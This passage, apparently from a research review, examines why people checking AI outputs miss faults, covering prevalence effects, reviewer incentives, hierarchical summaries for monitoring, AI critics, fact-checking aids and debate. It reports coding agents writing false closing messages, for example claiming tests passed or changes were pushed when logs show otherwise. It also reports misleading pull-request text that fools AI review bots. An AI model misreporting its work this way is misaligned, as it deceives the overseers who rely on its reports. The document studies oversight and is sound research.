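| Little | 89% | 10% | 9 | 99 |
| Moderate | 80% | 5% | 8 | 50 |
| A lot | 57% | 1% | 6 | 10 |

A reviewer who flags 99 sound outputs to catch nine faults will probably hear complaints. If she responds by requiring a lot of evidence before flagging anything, she misses more than a third of the faults she used to catch. Her detection rate then looks like that of someone with worse judgment, but a course on recognising bugs wouldn't address the cause. It would help more to reduce the trouble that false alarms cause, for instance by letting her send doubtful cases to a colleague. Stopping the search sooner is a different problem, because it reduces the effort she puts into checking.

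The table may also explain why a similar shift seemed to lead to more missed cancers in Norway than in England. Requiring a moderate amount of evidence instead of a little before flagging a case avoids 49 false alarms and misses about one more fault. The next step avoids another 40 false alarms but misses more than two further faults. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English experts recall women on very slight signs to begin with, so greater reluctance mostly removes false alarms.

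Telling people to expect more targets may not be enough to undo the effect. In research on lung nodules, radiologists who expected nodules to be common took 2.32 seconds longer to decide, but the expectation had no direct effect on their accuracy. Rare targets can also go unnoticed in practice. In an undercover operation that the 2024 paper mentions, airport screeners failed to detect over 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives. Nobody ran the same test at an airport where weapons were common, so we can't tell how many of those misses came from rarity.

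There is much less evidence about rare AI errors. Naito argues that reviewers check less when errors are rare, so judging the output of more accurate models takes less effort largely because people skip some of the checking. Lijo found that a language model acting as the reviewer did check less when it believed errors were rare, but did not show this in people. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers repaired far fewer silent defects after a single task with correct code, but that result comes from six people.

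If people who check AI outputs miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as other searchers do, then experiments overstate how well reviewers perform at work. Friedman and colleagues gave wrong conclusions to seven of their 15 answers, and a third of the tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had a silent defect. A company whose agent makes a mistake in 1% of tasks should expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share than participants did in those studies. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups the same faulty outputs, mixed with a few sound ones for one group and with hundreds for the other.

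### Fewer hours per patent application

Patent examiners search earlier patents and publications to decide whether an invention is new enough to patent. The US patent office gives examiners a set number of hours per application, and fewer hours once they are promoted. Frakes and Wasserman used these promotions as a natural experiment, a change that researchers did not arrange but can study as if they had. According to Naito's summary, examiners searched less and granted more patents after promotion, and those patents were less valid on average.

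Examiners who get promoted have normally become better at their job, so a decline in ability is an unlikely explanation. Their decisions got worse probably because they could read less, but a manager who saw only the verdicts would conclude that they had become less perceptive.

A senior examiner may also have less supervision, or may have grown more lenient with experience. Experience would probably change decisions gradually over the years, so a jump at each promotion would suggest that the cause is the hours or something else that comes with the new grade.

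The office still handles the applications, so its coverage looks complete, but examiners who are short of time grant more of them instead of letting a backlog build up. This is probably because refusing an application takes more work than granting one. To refuse, an examiner has to find the earlier invention and write a reasoned rejection. Code reviewers face the same imbalance, since they can approve a pull request with one click but have to explain what is wrong to send it back.

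Faster reading seems to have done much less harm in breast screening. One likely reason is that experts take in a lot from an image at a glance. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that they can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second whether an image contains an abnormality. The rest of the search then confirms or corrects that impression. A patent examiner can't judge at a glance whether an earlier patent describes the same invention, because the examiner has to find that patent first. Checking whether a function handles refunds, or whether a path check lets in a neighbouring folder, also takes several steps. For checks like these, the patent office is probably a better guide than breast screening to what happens when reviewers have to hurry.

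### What it costs to keep a person checking

Reviewers with enough time and skill may still not think a careful check is worth the trouble. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that this problem gets worse as AI improves. When the AI is rarely wrong, a reviewer spends almost all her effort on correct outputs, and an employer has to pay more to make sure she keeps checking them.

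A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer $10 worth of effort and detects 80% of faults. Her employer can't see whether she checked. It pays her for each output unless a fault later comes to light, and a fault that escapes costs the company $50,000. If she skips the check, she loses her pay only when the output is faulty. Checking is worthwhile for her only if

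pay × share of faulty outputs × detection rate ≥ cost of effort.

| Faulty outputs | Average loss a check prevents | Cost of effort | Pay needed per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4,000 | $10 | $125 |
| 1% | $400 | $10 | $1,250 |
| 0.1% | $40 | $10 | $12,500 |

In every row, checking prevents harm worth more than the reviewer's effort. But when only 1% of outputs are faulty, the employer would have to pay $1,250 to prevent an average loss of $400, so it does better to skip the review. The pay has to rise because it depends on an event that hardly ever happens, and a reviewer who approves everything will nearly always get away with it. According to Wharton, a rational organisation might then delay the AI system, use it without people and accept some failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps its reviewers engaged.

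This is a limit on effort. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't help, because each would face the same temptation, and training would help only if it made checking easier or helped reviewers catch more faults. If this argument is right, a reviewer's detection rate will also fall as the AI becomes more reliable, even if her workload and knowledge stay the same. That decline could look like the prevalence effect, but an experimenter could distinguish the two by paying some reviewers well for each fault they find. If those reviewers catch the same share of faults when faults are rare as when they are common, the decline was due to a lack of effort.

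The cost depends heavily on how the employer pays the reviewer. If she gets a bonus for each fault she finds, the average payment per output can stay at $10 however rare the faults are. But with one faulty output in 1,000, each bonus would have to be $12,500, and she would go almost every working day without one. The employer can avoid this by planting known faults in 5% of the outputs. A bonus of $250 per find is then enough, and the employer can also keep track of her detection rate. Airports already add images of fake weapons to real luggage scans. The method works only if reviewers can't tell planted faults from real ones, and someone has to remove every planted fault before the output goes to a customer.

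Wharton also recommends AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. A reviewer who knows that nearly all the faults occur in a tenth of the outputs can check only that tenth. In the calculation, the fault rate there is 10% and each fault found costs $125. An AI system with the same number of faults scattered at random costs much more to oversee.

Professional standards may sustain attention better than the calculation assumes. Wharton says that norms alone are not enough when AI rarely fails, yet the English mammogram readers kept finding cancers at nearly the same rate through long sessions, although about 99% of the women had none. The readers care about the patients, and the screening programme monitors their results closely. Each year they take a test with known cases and compare their results with their colleagues', and each month their centres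 review the cancers that appeared between screenings. A missed cancer usually becomes apparent within a few years. A company can copy the tests, but it may never learn which approvals were wrong if the faults have no noticeable effects.

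## Tests of summaries and other shortened records

Patent examiners with fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents. A shorter record could help reviewers avoid this problem because they would have time to read all of it, but only if it still contains the evidence of a fault.

### Summaries of summaries

In hierarchical summarization, a program splits a long record into parts. A language model summarizes each part, then summarizes batches of those summaries, and repeats until about a page is left. If the program links each summary to the text it was made from, a reader who doubts a line can trace it back through the earlier summaries to the original record.

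Suppose a log contains 100 facts that a careful reviewer would want to know, and each level of summary keeps 95% of the facts that reach it. After three levels, about 86 are left (0.95³ = 0.857). Even an expert who reads only the top summary cannot judge the other 14. Reviewers who recognize 60% of the faults they see evidence of would catch 51% of all faults. The loss is greater when a fault appears only as a contradiction between two facts, such as an agent learning that a file is in use and later deleting it. If the losses are independent, both facts reach the top summary only 74% of the time.

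Links help more with a distorted line than with a missing fact, because a missing fact leaves no line to open.

### OpenAI's book summaries

In the best-known early test, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on novels that averaged over 100,000 words. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model usually took four rounds of summarizing to produce a summary of the whole book.

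The labelers who supplied the training data took over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks. The researchers therefore asked them to judge each summary only against the text the model had been given. At the bottom level, that text was a passage of around 600 tokens. At higher levels, it was a set of the model's own summaries, so a labeler could tell whether a new summary matched the earlier ones but not whether the earlier ones matched the book.

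In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks a character for her hand. He is asking her to dance, as the rest of the chapter makes clear, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he wanted her hand in marriage. A labeler at the next level up would have had no reason to question this. Other information can be lost because it looks unimportant in every passage where it occurs, such as an early clue in a mystery or resentment that builds up through small details.

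To test the final summaries, the researchers had two people read each of 40 new books in full. These readers gave the whole-book summaries significantly lower scores than labelers had given any of the individual steps, because errors had accumulated from step to step. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned his presidency. The method solved the reading problem well enough to train a model, but anyone relying on the step-by-step ratings would have overestimated the quality of the final summaries.

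Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labelers consult the original text when the summaries were confusing, but decided against it partly because their models could process only 2,048 tokens at a time. Newer models can process far more and so need fewer levels of summaries.

### Anthropic's computer-use summaries

Anthropic's model Claude can operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how the company watches for misuse of this ability. Claude first summarizes each interaction, reducing what can be hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred tokens. It then combines hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, into a report on possible harms that cites particular interactions.

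The second level can help a reviewer judge better as well as read less. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A reviewer can't tell which from one interaction but might be able to from a summary of hundreds.

In a study by Sumers and colleagues, members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. The study doesn't report how much time the summaries saved or how many harmful users they missed. The 98% is also an average over a varied sample, and it may not hold for people hiding misuse, who will try to keep it out of the summaries.

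When the report on a user suggested a violation, the team read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. This check exposes false alarms but would rarely reveal a violation that a report had missed. The compressor engineers addressed that problem by sampling units that had raised no alarm. Their remedy is harder to apply to customers' sessions because, as Sumers and colleagues note, having people read unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns.

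### Tools for reading agent transcripts

Some tools shorten a transcript without paraphrasing it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends counting messages and searching for phrases such as "permission denied" to find patterns worth investigating. The tool in *Transect* (2026) puts labelled activities, recorded events and token use on a timeline, and reviewers can jump from the timeline to the source transcript. The tool Docent has language model assistants that help users navigate transcripts.

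Two experiments found that people were faster and more accurate with a reorganized record. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), participants answered multiple-choice questions about a coding agent's work, using either a condensed visual trace or the agent's ordinary log. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants used a new interface and an existing dashboard to look for key information in agents' records.

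| Experiment | Time with the new view | Wrong answers, new view | Wrong answers, ordinary view |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Watching to Steering* | 44.0 seconds per question, down from 99.7 | 5% | 24% |
| *AgentGUI* | Shorter for all five types of question | 7% | 20% |

In both experiments, the researchers wrote the questions, so participants knew what to look for. Someone who is asked where a run went wrong already knows that it did, while a reviewer who has to approve or reject an agent's work doesn't know whether anything went wrong.

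*HANSEL* (2026) is closer to that job. Participants checked the answers of web-browsing agents and took less time when a tool extracted the evidence for them. But the researchers compared times only for the 88 trials in which participants reached the correct verdict, so we can't tell from the comparison whether faster checking let more errors through. With the tool, participants started with the extracted evidence rather than the full record 95.7% of the time, so the tool largely determined what they looked at first.

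### Three studies of people checking an agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve participants, that used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

In the first, participants used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries in between. They found it long and repetitive. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." That was a failure of effort, since the participant had read and understood the warning sign.

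In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with citations, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Wrong answers missed | Right answers misjudged | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 14 of 23 | 1 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with citations | 11 of 23 | 2 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
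| Requirements and assumptions | 8 of 23 | 0 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The list of requirements gave the best results but took the longest. Each kind of summary was tested on its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Thinking aloud also added to the times.

Even with the best summary, which gave them much less to read, participants missed about a third of the wrong answers. They turned to the full record, which was on the same screen, only 14 times in 105 reviews. The most common reason they gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Some hadn't opened all the screenshots.

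The summaries also contained some of the agent's mistakes. The researchers wrote them by hand from the agent's account of its work, and marked a requirement as met if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. A participant could then go wrong by trusting the summary, by not opening the evidence, or by misreading it, and the scores don't separate these causes.

For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed (a gain of 0.18). When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right.

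With twelve people, a small change in accuracy is easy to miss, and it could decide whether the interface is worth using. Lijo proposes dividing the minutes saved per task by the increase in the share of outputs with an undetected fault. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but three more faults per 100 outputs go undetected, it is worthwhile only if the average fault takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

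Controlled evidence about people is therefore thin, and none of these results isolates the effect of what a summary leaves out. A better experiment would plant faults in agents' records and include evidence of only some of them in the summaries. It would then randomly assign reviewers to read the summary, the full record or both. If only reviewers who had the full record caught the faults left out of the summary, the cause would be omission. If all three groups missed the faults that were visible in the summary, the cause would be judgment or effort.

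### When the agent writes the summary

Developers often see only a coding agent's closing message about its work. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such messages with the logs of 5,851 real sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical message made four claims. On average, the messages referred to 9.4% of the actions. In a test without human participants, a language model read only the message and tried to reconstruct the kinds of action in the log. It scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

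A low percentage isn't necessarily a fault, because a message that listed every action would be as long as the log. The measure also gives reading a file the same weight as deleting one. The false claims are more worrying. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching test files without running any tests. Another wrote that it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, but the log showed no push.

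The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action in the log for 63. They deliberately drew the claims from several categories, so the proportion doesn't apply to agents' claims in general. A language model judged the same claims and accepted 66, including 37 that the human coder had rejected. A company that used a similar model to check its agents' messages might therefore approve many unsupported claims.

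Agents also dropped over a quarter of their planned steps on average. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its closing message resembled the plan rather than the work it had done. A developer who compares the message with the plan may find that they match, even though the agent did something else.

Descriptions of pull requests can also misstate what was done, though serious mismatches seem to be uncommon. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored how well the descriptions of 23,247 agent-written pull requests matched the code. They classed 406 (1.7%) as badly mismatched, with rates from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. In a hand-labelled sample, the score detected only 55% of the bad mismatches, and about a quarter of those it flagged were false alarms. Among the partial and complete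 mismatches that the researchers sorted by hand, the most common type (45.4%) was a description of changes the agent had never made.

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the badly mismatched pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others. They may have noticed the false descriptions, but some of these pull requests were easy to reject for other reasons. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the change isn't empty and that the description isn't a leftover template. Rejecting an empty change takes much less judgment than noticing a false claim about working code.

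Other comparisons are more favourable to the agents. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were generally close in meaning to the code changes. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. The agents' notes on individual changes matched the code slightly better than people's did (0.72 against 0.68 on a similarity scale), while their summaries of whole pull requests matched slightly worse (0.86 against 0.88). But a description can be similar in meaning to the code and still be false. "Only opens files inside /safedir" would probably score well against the faulty path check, because both are about the same thing.

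False descriptions can also mislead AI reviewers. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that removing misleading descriptions, comments and commit messages let AI review bots detect known security holes again in 28 of 32 cases. The bots had missed the other four even with neutral text. Warnings seem to work less well, since *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that telling AI reviewers to ignore such context didn't solve the problem.

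Neither result comes from human reviewers, and Alexopoulos and colleagues expect that people would find their false descriptions suspicious. Removing the description would also slow a person down more, because she would have to work out what the change is for before she could look for faults. She could instead form a first opinion from the code and then read the description.

### Who decides what is important

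If a reviewer knows in advance which facts will determine her verdict, such as whether the agent ran the tests and whether it deleted anything, a summary can list exactly those facts, with a link to each. She then has less to read but still decides what the facts mean.

Wu and colleagues found some evidence that a model's summaries are more useful when it is given the reader's question. They tried to answer 100 questions about books and film scripts from their model's summaries. Ordinary summaries contained the full answer to 10. When the model was given the question at every level of summarizing, its summaries contained the answer to 29. The researchers graded this small test themselves, and some of the questions seemed to be about the wrong book. But the source texts were the same both times, so the model must have been leaving out useful facts when it wasn't given the question.

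If a reviewer asks only whether anything is wrong, the summarizer has to guess what could be wrong before it can choose what to keep. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 72% of failed agent runs contained earlier evidence that contradicted the error. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on that evidence. A model that summarized such a run might overlook the contradiction for the same reason the agents did, and leave it out. The reviewer would then approve the run without having seen the evidence, and her mistake would look like poor judgment in the company's records.

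Researchers have started to test whether models can make this choice well. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which AI monitors look for important decisions that an agent didn't point out to its user, such as assumptions it made when the instructions were incomplete. The monitors also have to find the evidence so the user can check it. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists determining whether the evidence is sufficient and the conclusions are valid among the remaining challenges.

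A company can estimate how often its summaries omit important facts by having people read randomly chosen sessions in full and compare them with the summaries. If the readers find no important omissions in 300 sessions, the company can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that at most about 1% of its summaries have one, provided the readers recognize an important fact when they see it.

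## Experiments in which AI critiques, evidence or debates help the reviewer

A summary gives the reviewer less to read, but she still has to find the fault herself. Other tools point out a possible fault, quote evidence about it or debate it, and experiments with them can show why reviewers miss faults. If a reviewer corrects her verdict after a critic points out the flaw, she could recognise it but hadn't found it. A reviewer who follows wrong advice has misjudged a mistake that was in front of her, so a better search wouldn't have helped.

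Neither inference is certain. Suppose an AI critic comments on the /safedir pull request that files in /safedir_private would also pass the check. The reviewer who was short of time might now reject the change, but so might the one who misunderstood file paths and the one who hadn't bothered to open the file. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to vary how much the help reveals and test what happens when it is wrong.

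### Critiques of short summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment of this kind at OpenAI, in which language models were trained to criticise summaries by imitating critiques that people had written. Each summary was at most a paragraph long and dealt with one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. One summary gave the setting as a medieval kingdom, although the story's narrator ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve". The critique was that the story is actually set in a video game, which anyone who knows Minecraft can confirm within seconds of looking at the right line. The method helps only if, as here, checking a critique is easier than finding the flaw.

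Labelers looking for flaws in summaries found about 50% more when they had a model's critiques. In a second test, people wrote deliberately misleading summaries, and labelers with critiques found the intended flaws 50% more often. Most of the texts were under 2,048 tokens, which takes about six minutes to read, so labelers without critiques probably missed these flaws in material they could have read in full.

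Most of the flaws in the assisted condition came directly from the model's critiques, which supplied about as many as unaided labelers found in total. Assisted labelers reported about one and a half times as many flaws as unaided labelers, so they must have found only about half as many themselves. The critic may have listed the obvious flaws first, or people may have searched less once they had a list. The second explanation would be worse, because reviewers who stop searching will miss whatever the critic misses.

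Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could explain the flaw. They found no clear trend of explanation catching up with detection as models got larger. If a model detects a flaw but can't describe it, the reviewer gets a warning without an explanation to check.

### CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a critic for code, using human ratings of its critiques. A rater who can't see a bug won't mark down a critique for missing it, so the team planted bugs in the code.

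1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if she had caught it in review.
2. She checks that an existing AI critic misses it in at least one of three attempts.
3. She ranks several AI critiques of the altered code, knowing what they should have found.
4. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and the researchers train CriticGPT to write critiques that it scores highly.

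Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests. The researchers suspect this happened because raters agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to compare them with.

On code with planted bugs, CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more bugs than the contractors, who spent about fifty minutes on each example. Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, they preferred the models' critiques 63% of the time. Those mistakes were easier to spot, since people had already caught them once.

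McAleese and colleagues read the reviews to find out why the contractors had missed so much. They attributed this mainly to short reviews with few comments, then to missing knowledge, and lastly to bugs that were hard to spot. If this ranking is right, the contractors' biggest weakness was that they stopped looking too soon. But the ranking rests on the researchers' impressions, and a reviewer may also write a short review because she doesn't know what else could be wrong.

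In another test, contractors started from a form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments. Their critiques were substantially more comprehensive than the ones they wrote alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They usually kept CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. So the contractors mostly judged problems the AI had found rather than searching for their own.

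Contractors judged CriticGPT's comments only moderately well. CriticGPT sometimes invented bugs or complained about trivia, much more often than people did. Contractors who worked from its comments submitted fewer of these spurious complaints than CriticGPT did alone, but more than contractors without help. They must have recognised some false comments and let through others that they would not have written themselves.

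McAleese and colleagues could make CriticGPT invent fewer bugs, but it then caught fewer real ones. For each piece of code, it generated 28 candidate critiques and submitted the one with the highest score, which was its predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus led to longer critiques, with more real bugs and more invented ones. The researchers don't know which balance is best for training, and it probably depends on how reliably the people reading the critiques can reject false comments.

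They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating 6% of the time.

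This looks like strong evidence that people could recognise problems they hadn't found, but the comparison slightly overstates how much the critic helped. The critic also selected the answers that people looked at again, and those probably contained more problems than the average "flawless" answer. There was also no gold label, so some contractors may have agreed with a persuasive critique that was wrong.

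### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

Jain and colleagues ran a fact-checking study in which they knew the right answers and varied what the AI told people. The 1,918 sentences to be checked came from Gemini's replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer. People recruited online matched that verdict 75.1% of the time.

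The researchers also built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains whether they support each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict, which matched the gold label 87.7% of the time. They used the share of usable runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence, and the AI was more accurate when its confidence was higher.

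The AI's confidence was 62% or less on 280 sentences. It did worse than people on these, so Jain and colleagues used the majority verdict of several human raters for them and the AI's verdict for the rest.

| Who judged the 280 doubtful sentences | Correct on those 280 | Correct on the other 1,638 (AI alone) | Correct on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.5% | 92% | 87.7% |
| People without help | 71.3% | 92% | 89.3% |
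| People with the AI's search results and quotations | 84.5% | 92% | 91.3% |

The combination did better than either the AI or people alone. The last row probably overstates somewhat how much the quotations helped, because the researchers let people from earlier experiments take part, and those people had become better at the task. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they measured the result on.

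The 92% follows from the other figures, and it means that the AI was wrong on about 125 sentences that no person checked, three quarters of the roughly 167 errors left in the best version. In terms of the catch rate, coverage is now the larger problem, but the company would need better raters before more reading would help. On sentences where the AI was confident, these raters were less accurate than the AI, so replacing its verdicts with theirs would have added errors.

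### Quotations, reasoning and verdicts

Jain and colleagues tested which kind of help works by running ten groups at the same time. Each group had about 72 raters, and nobody was in more than one. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The results below are for individual raters on the 280 doubtful sentences.

| What raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
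|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is what the other two figures in that row imply, given that the AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences.)

Quotations helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The raters could have found the same web pages themselves, so part of their difficulty was finding the relevant passage. Having more to read wasn't enough, since a group that saw the AI's search results without selected quotations scored 68.7%, only slightly better than the group with no help. However, the difference between this group and the one given quotations could be due to chance.

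Even when the screen showed the quotations that had led the AI to the right verdict, raters reached the wrong one about a fifth of the time, so finding the passage wasn't their only difficulty. Some quotations may have been hard to interpret, and some raters may not have read them closely.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters more when the AI was right but caused clear over-reliance when it was wrong. Raters judged 61.5% of the AI's failures correctly without help, but only about 45% when they saw its verdict and reasoning, even though they had read several warnings that the AI might be misleading.

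Showing a verdict alone did no statistically clear harm, but showing it with a confidence score did, even though the score was low for all of these sentences. Raters seem to have been swayed most by verdicts that came with an explanation or a score.

Whether a tool is still useful despite over-reliance depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the table stayed the same, showing the reasoning and verdicts would beat showing quotations alone whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The AI was right on only 60.5% of the doubtful sentences, so quotations alone worked better there. On sentences where the AI was more confident, the researchers found that some other forms of help beat quotations, but people with any kind of help were still less accurate than the AI by itself. It therefore makes most sense to send people the doubtful sentences and show them the quotations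 without the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

### Paying raters to be careful

Raters might follow a wrong verdict because doing so saves effort. To test this, Jain and colleagues offered new groups a bonus worth an hour's pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus slowed people down, so it probably made them try harder.

Among raters without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, though their overall accuracy didn't clearly improve. So some of their mistakes on hard sentences were due to low effort. But raters who could earn the bonus still over-relied on the AI. Those who saw its reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse on the sentences it got wrong than those without AI help.

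This suggests that over-reliance came mostly from poor judgment, since people who tried harder were still misled. The bonus was an imperfect test, because average accuracy on these sentences was below 70% and some raters may have thought they couldn't reach the 80% target. A payment for each correct rating would have given everyone a reason to check more carefully.

### Rating time and practice

Every form of this help made raters take longer on each sentence. Search results without selected quotations slowed them most, perhaps because raters read the results more carefully when they had nothing else. Showing the AI's confidence also seemed to add time.

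In the first experiment, where nobody had help, raters averaged 25.2 ratings an hour. The ten later groups, nine of which had help, averaged 14.2, or about four and a quarter minutes per sentence. These groups also rated harder sentences, so the help accounts for only part of the difference. In the follow-up where everyone had search results and quotations, raters averaged 14.8.

A manager short of reviewers should therefore not expect such an assistant to make them work faster. The combined system saved time by sending fewer sentences to people. At the assisted pace of 14.8 sentences an hour, one person could check the 280 doubtful sentences in 19 hours, while checking all 1,918 at the unaided pace would take 76. It was also more accurate than people alone and took a quarter of their time for the same number of ratings per sentence.

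Some of the help stopped improving accuracy as raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of raters, about 471 people per group, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the doubtful sentences. The latter was slightly higher than less practised raters had reached with quotations. Quotations now made no detectable difference, and the AI's full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

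Perhaps practised raters could find the relevant passages themselves and so didn't need the quotations. The people who kept coming back may also have been more motivated or more able than those who left, so practice may not be the only cause. Either way, a developer who tests an assistant on newcomers and then keeps it in use could make its best reviewers perform worse.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

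One of the ten groups saw a debate in which the AI argued in one column that the sentence was accurate and in another that it was inaccurate, with evidence for each. These raters scored 64.9%, no better than those without help and significantly worse than those who saw only search results and quotations. They didn't over-rely on the AI, but they gained nothing when it was right. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, so they may have ignored it. The researchers also hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, and neither side could reply to the other.

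Debate did better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they weren't allowed to read. Two debaters who had the story argued for opposite answers and could show short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. In the comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The 19 participants, most of them student debaters at New York University, took turns as judges and debaters.

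When the debaters were people, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 sessions with a single adviser. Michael and colleagues estimate that the highest possible score was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had doubtful answers. In an average debate, the judge saw 3.5% of the story.

This result is mainly about finding evidence rather than judging it. The experiment deliberately kept the judges from reading the text, but two opposing debaters could largely make up for that because they had an interest in finding the decisive passages. A single adviser could leave those passages out. In 52% of the cases where judges got the answer wrong after hearing one adviser, they had failed to get key evidence from an adviser who was arguing for the wrong answer.

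The researchers also sorted the roughly two dozen debates that ended in a wrong verdict, sometimes giving one debate several causes.

| What went wrong | Share of wrong verdicts in debates |
|---|---|
| Honest debater didn't use important evidence | 46% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% |
| Judge stopped after one round or straight after changing sides | 33% |
| Dishonest debater exploited the judge's false intuition | 29% |

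The first of these is still a failure of search, but by the debater. The last is a failure of judgment. The other two look more like low effort, particularly stopping early, but the rules encouraged judges to be brief by slightly lowering their score for each extra round. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round before a judge can stop.

They also tried GPT-4 as debater and adviser and found that debate didn't help. Judges reached the correct verdict 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single adviser. GPT-4 quoted much less than people did and lied unconvincingly. Judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Because a single adviser is most harmful when it lies well, the comparison needed to be repeated with stronger models.

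### Debates about facts the judge does not know

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable model, and collected 507 decisions from people across five experiments. Participants first chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development. One pair was about whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research that it later dropped. Participants then read a three-round debate, with at most 100 words per turn, and chose again. Another group questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements.

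| Help | People | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | 58 → 68 |
| Single advocate | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 | 57 → 73 |

After talking to an advocate, people were more confident but no more accurate. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one almost as often as the reverse, whereas after a debate most switches were from wrong to right. People apparently couldn't tell a good case from a bad one when they heard only one side.

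The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. The debate group happened to start below 50%, where even random changes of mind tend to help. If the 23 people who switched had done so at random, about 13 or 14 would have ended up with the right answer, compared with the 19 who did. Two other groups read debates in the same way before discussing them. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%.

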